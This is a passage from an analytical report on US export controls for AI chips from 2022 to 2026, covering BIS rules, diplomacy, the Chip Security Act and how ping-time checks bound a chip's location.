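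Other things changed in the same months. President Trump took office the day DeepSeek released R1. By the time the House bill appeared, his administration had rescinded the January rule without announcing a replacement. Reuters noted that he was also touring the Middle East that week and announcing deals to send AI chips there, despite growing opposition from some in the US government. Even without R1, a lawmaker could have wanted location checks because the old limits were being removed and many more chips were about to leave the country.

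### "Accelerated" or "caused"

R1 cannot have been the origin of the export-control proposals or of BIS's interest in ping times, because both came before it. The dates are much weaker evidence about the Chip Security Act, which came afterwards. To tell whether R1 caused the bill, we would need to know what Congress would have done in the spring of 2025 without R1 but with the same smuggling reports and change of president.

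"Accelerated" describes DeepSeek's effect on Congress better than "caused" does, but it implies that a similar bill would have come later anyway. That is plausible, since the idea of location checks was already in a federal rule and evidence of smuggling kept growing, but it is not certain. A 2024 draft of the bill would be strong evidence for it. If no sponsor had considered location checks before reading about DeepSeek, it would be fair to say that DeepSeek caused the bill, but not the idea behind it.

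DeepSeek's effect on the choice of mechanism is harder to see. If SemiAnalysis's estimate was right and DeepSeek bought its H800s before the ban, about 50,000 of its 60,000 chips were sold to China lawfully, and a location check could have helped only with the 10,000 H100s. A lawmaker considering only DeepSeek's chips would more naturally have asked for lower performance limits, or for a licence requirement on the chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits. The Trump administration imposed such a requirement on the H20 on 15 April, the day before the committee published its report.

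## Export rules and diplomacy from 2022 to 2026

A government can use chip verification only if it has a rule or an agreement to verify. The United States had export rules for AI chips from October 2022, and with each revision BIS had to find out something new, such as who owned the buyer or who was renting the chips. American and Chinese officials also met several times during this period to discuss AI. If any of those meetings had moved towards limits on computing, the mechanisms that Shavit and others proposed for treaties would have had a use.

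### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls mainly targeted China, because BIS had concluded that China could use the most powerful chips to design weapons and monitor its citizens. Sales to buyers in Singapore or Dubai usually needed no licence, so BIS had no licence applications for most of the chips that might later reach China.

A year later, BIS revised the rule to close loopholes. It dropped the connection-speed test so that the rule would cover Nvidia's H800, and it added a limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a law firm's note, explains that the density limit was meant to stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips. Without it, a designer could have replaced one prohibited chip with three that each fell just below the limit on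 processing power.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. It expected to approve most applications for the additional countries that were not under a US arms embargo, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent was in an embargoed country. So BIS now had to know who owned the buyer as well as where the chip was. A location check would not reveal ownership, since a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai could keep its chips at the declared location. The country requirement still did not cover Malaysia and Singapore, which feature in many of the smuggling cases.

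Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export licensing, said the purpose of the controls had not changed. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*, she describes efforts to keep China from "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future AI models might have, and to preserve an American lead. Supporters of compute agreements have a similar worry about dangerous capabilities, although they would want limits on American developers too. Kendler's agency could pursue the first aim only by restricting exports.

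### More chips for buyers who could show where they were

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies from 18 favoured countries, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Licence applications for Chinese buyers still faced a presumption of denial. BIS set quantity limits for everyone else.

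BIS expressed these limits in total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limits convert as follows:

| Buyer outside the favoured countries | Limit in H100s | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| One firm without a licence | 1,700 a year | The buyer certifies that it is within the limit |
| All buyers under ordinary licences in one country | About 50,000 in total to the end of 2027 | A purchase order with each application |
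| One "validated" data-centre operator in one country | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Security review, inventories twice a year, possible site visits and a way to verify location |

A validated operator could receive more chips than its whole country could otherwise import under licence. In return, the clause that mentions ping times required the operator to explain how it could verify that the chips stayed in the approved country.

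The condition was modest, since it did not require chips to report to BIS and let operators propose another method. It also applied only to operators seeking a national authorisation, which covered a single country. An American company with a universal authorisation could build data centres in many countries without describing any location check, though it had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between them.

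In some places, the clause also required more than ping times could show. Johor, a Malaysian hub for data-centre construction, lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. A method accurate to 100 kilometres could show that a chip in Johor was not in China, but not that it was still in Malaysia.

The Diffusion Rule also created a need for workload verification, because an operator could break its limits on training without moving any chips. BIS placed new controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and validated operators could not train such models outside the favoured countries without permission. They could adapt an existing one if doing so used no more than 25% of the operations in its original training.

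The export regulation limited training runs, as a compute agreement probably would. BIS set the operators' allocations so that their clusters would be about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. One stated benefit was more time to develop safety measures before the largest clusters spread around the world. But BIS relied on certifications and records to enforce the training limits, without signed counts of operations from the chips.

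### The rule goes, location verification stays

The Trump administration announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission took another 18 months, and in June 2026 the regulations still contained the ping-time clause, which set a location requirement.

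Together with the announcement, BIS published new guidance that advised companies on how to prevent diversion and warned them about supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies. BIS now treated such a customer as a red flag, a sign that the chips might serve a prohibited military or weapons purpose. This gave sellers more reason to check their customers, but BIS did not tell them to check the chips after delivery.

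Location verification returned to official policy ten weeks later. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern. It gave the task to the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council, which were to work with industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

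The recommendation to "explore" location verification did not require anyone to install anything. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that the cost and the method were still undecided. The new administration had discarded Biden's quantity limits, country tiers and controls on model weights, but it kept the idea of checking where chips were. Its reason was enforcement, since the recommendation appeared in a passage on creative ways to enforce export controls.

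As Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out, the plan did not restrict remote access, so customers the US government distrusted could still rent a large cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

### If China can buy the chips legally

The administration also loosened controls on China itself. In the summer of 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, sell less powerful chips such as the H20 there in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consultancy, compared this deal with the Action Plan's proposals for tighter enforcement and concluded that the policy was more complex than a simple loosening. In December, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

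By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The total is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. But none of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

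A government that approves 880,000 chips for China may have little reason to check whether a few thousand others have gone there. If it wants China to have American chips, it loses little through smuggling except control over the terms of sale. For a licensed H200, location verification would add almost nothing, since BIS already knows the chip is in China. BIS would want to know whether Tencent had passed the chip to a military institute, perhaps in the same city, and ping times could not show that.

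But the December decision left the ban on Blackwell chips in place, and a buyer who wants a B300 may not be satisfied with an H200. Location checks could still help BIS find smuggled Blackwell chips.

Location checks could also allow more exports to other countries. The Diffusion Rule is the clearest official example, because an operator that could verify the location of its chips and met the other conditions qualified for a far larger allocation. Burga proposed a similar exchange for small buyers and noted that a different version could reduce restrictions overall by exempting more of the secure chips. The Action Plan also aimed to sell more American AI technology to allies. A government with that aim has more use for location checks than one that keeps its chips at home, because it has more chips abroad to track.

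This answers the objection in principle, but BIS has barely tried it. The agency never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and its 2026 terms for selling H200s to China relied on other checks. In late November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. It did so while preparing for hostile congressional hearings, not in return for permission to sell more.

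### Renting instead of buying

Remote access had grown partly because of the wording of the October 2023 rule. The rule barred exporters from sending chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but BIS did not expressly say whether this ban covered chips for a data centre that rented computing power to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Chinese developers could use the chips there without the cost and risk of smuggling them.

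BIS addressed this with the interim rule it released on 16 November 2026. The rule's threshold of 12 million units is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre already serving Chinese companies above that level has 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries with a higher risk of diversion, so BIS will now have applications on file for many of the chips there.

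To comply, a data centre must know who its customers are, including whether they have any indirect Chinese ownership. If it cannot or will not provide this information, the chip seller must resolve that red flag before shipping, according to National Law Review. BIS also counts capacity across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by renting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings. Checking this requires ownership records and rental contracts.

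One exemption may require a check on what the chips compute. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, need no licence if the company reports its use of the exemption to BIS. A Chinese shopping company could rent chips for this purpose and then train a language model on them, and the chip owner's records would look the same. Workload verification could distinguish the two uses if it worked well enough, but BIS chose to rely on reporting.

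The rule also raises doubts about the extent of BIS's authority. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rented computing. BIS now claims that the prohibition has applied since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice that providing computing power was not an export. BIS described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

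### What the diplomats discussed

The first global AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, two weeks after BIS announced its October revisions. The United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, accidentally or deliberately. The declaration set no limit on training or computing, so it contained nothing to verify with chips. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also endorsed plans to test new models for safety.

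President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed later that month to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was the closest thing to a forum for a compute agreement, since it involved only the two countries that would matter most to one. But American officials had told reporters beforehand that US technology policies were not up for negotiation. The Chinese side used the meeting to protest against US restrictions on its AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

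In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns military command systems, so counting the operations of chips in commercial data centres would not show whether either side was complying.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, the prospects for a compute agreement were worse. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, which China signed. In the same speech, Vance promised to protect American chips from theft and misuse. The new administration had rejected the broad approach to AI safety that might have led to a compute agreement, but it still wanted to enforce export controls.

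None of these meetings was a negotiation that could have used treaty verification, which would have required at least a proposed limit and two governments willing to discuss inspection. The two governments did not announce a regular dialogue on AI until September 2026.

Governments negotiated over chips, but mostly about diversion. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country could double its allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. After the United States dropped the rule, the United Arab Emirates committed to preventing diversion as part of a May 2025 deal for access to American chips. These were agreements between states about AI computing, and location checks could have supported them, but they placed obligations on the buyer's side and did not limit how much computing the United States could use.

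### Why enforcement had the advantage

One explanation for why research turned to chip smuggling is that export-control enforcement had an agency to carry it out (BIS), a statute that authorised it and bipartisan support, while no governments were negotiating a compute agreement. Researchers who wanted governments to use their mechanisms would then have written for BIS, regardless of their views on treaties.

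The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave enforcement a large advantage in speed over a treaty, which would have needed China's consent before it could limit anything there. Under the act, BIS can impose controls without proposing them first. BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the October 2022 rule, all after issuing it. When companies asked for more time, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

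Burga comes closest to giving the institutional reason. He argues that the 2018 act lets BIS attach conditions to exports, and he calls the Diffusion Rule's location clause the most concrete recent example. He also cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS relaxed its rules for companies that sent sensitive data abroad with strong encryption. Cloud providers then adopted the standard and advertised it. But Burga was making a case to BIS, and he does not say that he or anyone else chose export controls because there were no treaty talks. CNAS put export controls first and international agreements later, which is consistent with that explanation but does not confirm it.

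Interest in location verification outlasted the Diffusion Rule in 2025, which suggests that it did not depend on Biden's approach to AI. Location verification reappeared in the Action Plan, and members of both parties backed a bill to require it. Support for treaty-style cooperation had no comparable base in Washington and did not survive the change of administration.

Yet BIS never required location verification for chips, although it had the 2018 act throughout these years. Burga blames a shortage of money and staff, and says BIS might also worry about writing conditions for technology not yet in wide use. Other parts of the government had to direct BIS to write the remote access rule, which suggests a further obstacle. Institutions seem to be a better explanation for why researchers addressed BIS than for what BIS did.

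The explanation may also have cause and effect partly reversed. At Geneva, China complained mainly about American restrictions, so the export controls may have helped prevent negotiations, and without negotiations, enforcement looked like the only option. No one can know whether China would have discussed limits on computing if the controls had not existed. Researchers also don't have to wait for negotiations to work on verification. In 1976, an international group of experts began designing a seismic network to detect nuclear tests, two decades before states concluded the treaty that banned all such tests. Shavit also worked on verification ahead of negotiations, but without government support comparable to that group's.

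In January 2025, BIS had reasons to verify both the location and the workloads of chips, because the Diffusion Rule limited where validated operators could keep their chips and what they could train on them. Under the same statute, BIS suggested a technical method for checking location but relied on paperwork for the training limits. This was most likely because ping times looked usable with existing chips, while nobody could offer BIS a comparably simple way to verify a training run.

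## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over it

BIS could have required location verification under its existing powers but never did. The Chip Security Act would order it to check on exported chips. By December 2026 the bill had been before Congress for 19 months. It was initially only about location verification, but later versions also accept other checks, including sending someone to count the chips.

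### From location verification to a choice of checks

Tom Cotton introduced the first version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in the Senate in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after the bill becomes law to require location verification on every controlled AI chip exported from the United States. The requirement would also cover chips already abroad, but only if they move to another foreign country or change hands within one. The bill does not specify a technique, but it requires those that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so the Secretary could not delay the rule until better ones arrived.

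The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Commerce gets a year instead of 180 days, and it no longer has to require location verification. Each exported chip needs a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it, and Commerce decides which kinds qualify.

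In June Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shows what he was willing to accept by then, though not what either chamber adopted. It defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
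- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another body Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification that uses software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
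|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted checks | Location verification | About four kinds, including periodic audits and ping-based location verification | The four kinds listed above |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce's rule must require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion | Commerce's rule may require such a report |
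| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them within two years | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The first two kinds of check require no mechanism in the chip. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could comply by certifying that its chips are still there. That may be reasonable, since a company that operates and repairs its own servers is less likely than a reseller to lose them. Huizenga's amendment also lets the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the department could reserve ping-based checks for the riskiest buyers.

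Audits are weaker than they look. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so owners who know the date can prepare, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did with dummy servers. If Commerce accepts a count of labelled boxes as an audit, it will be relying on the kind of check the dummy servers were allegedly meant to defeat.

The reporting requirement became stricter and then looser. Under the original bill, a licence holder had to report a problem only if it obtained credible information about one, so a company that never checked for problems would have had little to report. The committee's version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, so BIS would hear about chips that stopped responding. Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce decide whether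 to require such reports.

The amendment also provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a geofence would stop it working outside a permitted area. Nor does the amendment direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Bill Foster, the lead Democratic sponsor in the House, told Reuters in 2025 that his bill would cover tracking and would also stop unlicensed chips from booting, but only the tracking survived.

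Much of this happened early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version dated 15 July 2025, already has the one-year deadline, a similar list of mechanisms and the clause on kill switches. If Rehman is right to assume that pressure from industry lengthened the deadlines, it did so within ten weeks of the bill's introduction.

If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would send Congress its choice of mechanisms by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September and issue the final rule by the end of 2027. The study of further mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and companies might not have to install any of them until the end of 2030.

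### Would it work?

When the bill appeared, Jensen Huang was still denying any evidence of smuggling, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. By March 2026, the chip industry objected mainly to the bill's remedy. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said its members strongly opposed illegal diversion but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

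That describes the original bill better than the one the committee passed three weeks later. Audits are not new and do not happen on the chip. Even the original bill required only techniques that were feasible at the time of enactment, so an industry that could show none existed would have had a good argument against the rule.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* is the most detailed reply to these objections. The group is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. It was responding to a letter from trade associations, which argued that location checks had to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required them. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as evidence that the checks won't work. It notes that working prototypes already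 run on H100s, and quotes Nvidia as saying software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The associations also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips could not answer a ping. CAIS Action Fund replies that these sites could use audits or company certifications instead. This solves the problem for an honest owner, but a dishonest one could disconnect its servers to qualify for the easier check. Commerce would have to decide which buyers could choose audits.

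Foster gave a similar account. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia had privately told him that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster wants his bill to pass. But he is also a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts agreed when he told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology.

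If Foster's account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with "potentially infeasible", but it does not rebut "untested". Nvidia's engineers could be confident that they can write the software without knowing how well it would work against a smuggler with a copied key or a convincing fake network. Running a prototype on a few machines whose owners cooperate would not show that either. But the objection became harder to defend in late November, when Nvidia decided to require some overseas customers to use its own location software, Fleet Intelligence.

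### Would it make chips less secure?

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia publicly objected on security grounds, saying that its products had no backdoors (hidden ways around their normal protections) and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking. Foreign buyers could reasonably wonder what else the US government might ask Nvidia to add.

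CAIS Action Fund replies that the software does not need to be secret or able to control the chip. Owners would run it themselves over the secure channels they already use to manage their servers, and the software would have no access to the models or data on the chip. The group rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the police to read messages. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also describes the bill as cautious because it leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study.

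CAIS Action Fund overstates the legal protection, however, when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The clause only says the bill does not direct Commerce to require them. A chip maker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and another part of the same clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The security wording has also loosened. The July 2025 draft said the bill did not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, while the June 2026 amendment says "meaningfully undermine".

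The group's answer on privacy has a similar gap. The group says companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found a problem. Yet both the original bill and Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs to do so. Such a register would be much less intrusive than reading what the chips compute, but it would give the government more than an occasional report of a missing server.

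### Would it cost exports?

SIA warned that rushed security features could undermine trust in American chips worldwide. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a DQ India commentary published the week before the committee vote, made this point more precisely. It accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objected to the government requiring it because foreign buyers would then see American AI products as under Washington's control. Better engineering cannot fully solve this problem, because a customer who distrusts the US government may distrust even well-designed software that the government requires.

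Supporters expect the opposite effect. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders that the bill would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. CNAS and IAPS had made the same commercial argument, and it also appears in the bill's opening section, which says detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls".

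But the bill does not require BIS to loosen its rules. Commerce would only have to include any recommendations for doing so in its reports to Congress. The July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, while the June 2026 amendment refers only to "incentives". The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if existing powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips.

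Official cost figures do little to settle the matter. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that under the committee's version BIS would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million up to 2031. Such a small sum suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

CBO counted only what companies would spend on giving Commerce information on request. It put that cost below $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant burden on the private sector. It left out the cost of the mechanisms because AI chips already need an export licence, and federal law does not treat a new condition on a licence as a mandate. CBO also did not estimate lost or gained sales, though it expected BIS to deny more licences.

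### Who backed it, and for what reasons

Four representatives from each party introduced the House bill (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its backers in Congress cited smuggling and competition with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). He also said the bill was about winning "the AI Arms Race", a phrase that supporters of compute agreements use for what they want to prevent.

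Huizenga said the bill supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office argued from past smuggling cases and cited the Supermicro arrests, but conceded that "no tool is foolproof". Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. The indictment probably helps explain the committee's unanimous vote, which came one week after the arrests.

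Outside Congress, FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill because China had repeatedly smuggled American chips to train its models. FDD Action is the lobbying affiliate of the think tank FDD, so its support is unsurprising. CAIS Action Fund's support is more surprising, because the organisation behind it is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Its arguments to Congress resemble FDD Action's. It writes that smuggling strengthens adversaries, that verification would let American companies export more, and that "America's AI advantage depends on controlling our chips". It also presents the bill's narrowness as a virtue, since the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute".

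None of these supporters mentions an agreement between countries to limit AI computing. This omission is good evidence of which argument they expected to persuade Congress, but weaker evidence of what they wanted.

Rehman connects the bill with such an agreement. Writing on LessWrong in November 2026, shortly before joining a march against AI extinction in London, Rehman wanted Commerce's register of exported chips to be compulsory because the records "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman is not American, claims no legal expertise, and was commenting 18 months after the bill's introduction, so these comments are not evidence of the sponsors' aims. But the point about the register is sound, since Shavit's scheme for verifying agreements also depended on tracking where chips go.

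The register would still cover only one side, because Huizenga's amendment exempts every chip in the United States. China would hardly accept an agreement that let inspectors trace American chips in Malaysia but not in Texas.

The original bill came closer than its successors to what a compute agreement would need. It required a study of further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. These were meant to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips, but a treaty would need much the same technology. The study could also consider any mechanism that served a national security or foreign policy objective, which could in principle have been an arms control agreement.

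By June 2026 all of this was gone. The study's aims were now to detect diversion, improve compliance with export law, protect American technological leadership and respond to industry's concerns. Workload verification seems to have been dropped early, since the edits in the July 2025 draft leave little room for it. Commerce could still examine it as one of the "other" methods the amendment allows.

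Between May 2025 and June 2026, the bill narrowed towards enforcement. Its sponsors had put smuggling first from the beginning, and they gave up a study that might have led to something broader. The industry's complaints about invasive and unproven technology seem to explain the changes better than any change of mind about treaties.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy. Lawmakers rarely let it fail, so sponsors of other bills try to attach them to it. Each chamber writes its own version, negotiators merge the two, and both chambers vote on the result before it goes to the president. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

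Negotiators can also remove measures from a defence bill. Bloomberg's Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's bill. The act would have given American companies priority over China in buying AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. The Chip Security Act was at risk of being removed in the same way in 2026.

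The Senate's defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act when scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed intensified that November. The bill also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to get the Senate's provisions into the final bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. His promise suggests that the House version lacked at least some of them.

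The scrutiny made it harder for Nvidia to repeat its 2025 success. Within days, sponsors of all three bills called for their inclusion, and several cited Nvidia. Foster shared news of an investigation by the company's board and wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". On 3 December Huang faced hostile questions from the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. A senator who removed the Chip Security Act that week would have seemed to be doing Nvidia a favour.

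Democrats had also won control of Congress in the November elections, and Jeffries was due to become Speaker on 3 January, so opponents of the bill had little to gain from delay. The White House, which had backed Nvidia the year before, was by then offering its own additions to the AI Overwatch Act, though it had not endorsed any of the three bills. The scrutiny probably improved the Chip Security Act's chances of staying in the defence bill, but it cannot explain how the act got into it.

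Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. It was the first time he had signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". The Chip Security Act would still let Commerce choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

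According to the latest reports, from early December, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources expected the text within days.

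## Location verification: engineering analyses and tests

Huizenga's amendment lists three kinds of check, and only ping-based location verification uses the chip itself. In the other two, a person counts the chips or a company vouches for them. The Chip Security Act would leave the choice to Commerce, so it matters how well a chip's timed reply can show its location. Most of the public work on this is analysis and simulation, with a few small tests.

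### How a reply time limits distance

The check needs a server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with a private key that its owner cannot read. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back. Because the number is new, the owner cannot have prepared the reply in advance.
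3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The maximum distance between a chip and a landmark is d = v × t / 2, where t is the round-trip time and v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore in 3 milliseconds is at most 450 km away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but no part of China. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, even in a straight line through a vacuum.

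A slow reply proves much less. If the same chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy or the traffic takes a detour, the limit grows to 4,500 km and the circle includes Shenzhen, although the chip has not moved. An owner can therefore make a near chip look far away by delaying its replies, but making a far chip look near would require a signal faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented chips, calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. Sending the traffic through another country to disguise its origin makes the journey longer. A second machine in Singapore could reply quickly enough, but it could not sign the number without the chip's key.

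According to an anonymous implementation note that builds on IAPS's 2024 proposal, most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU has to handle the connection. The CPU must only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. If it could sign them itself, the landmark would be timing the CPU instead of the chip. In the note's design, each landmark typically takes 20 consecutive measurements and uses the shortest, which is least affected by other traffic. Each remaining millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

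### Finding a chip or ruling out China

In its 2024 report, IAPS considered other ways to locate a chip. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, while timing gives a position to within 10 to 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne still preferred timing, because a GPS receiver reports its own position and cheap equipment can feed it false signals. Satellite signals are also weak inside data centres. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens chip tracking to Find My, Apple's service for finding lost devices, but smugglers have a strong incentive to interfere with the signal that owners of lost phones do not.

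Brass and Aarne distinguish between locating a chip and showing that it is not in a forbidden country. Locating a chip involves drawing a circle around each of several landmarks and finding the area where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do the calculation. One searches for the most likely position, and the other starts from the position the owner claims and works out how far from it the chip could be in each direction.

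Both are difficult because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light, a 356-millisecond round trip shows only that two places are within about 53,000 km of each other. Any reply that takes longer than about 133 milliseconds can't narrow down a location, because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart.

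Showing that a chip is not in China is easier. A single landmark is enough if the reply comes quickly enough that the circle contains no Chinese territory, and it does not matter where in the circle the chip is. Brass and Aarne illustrate this with a landmark in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company has bought. In one case the company installs the chip in Tokyo, and in the other it resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. They used real delays between data centres in these cities and assumed that signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in optical fibre. The vacuum limits in this table come from the same delays:

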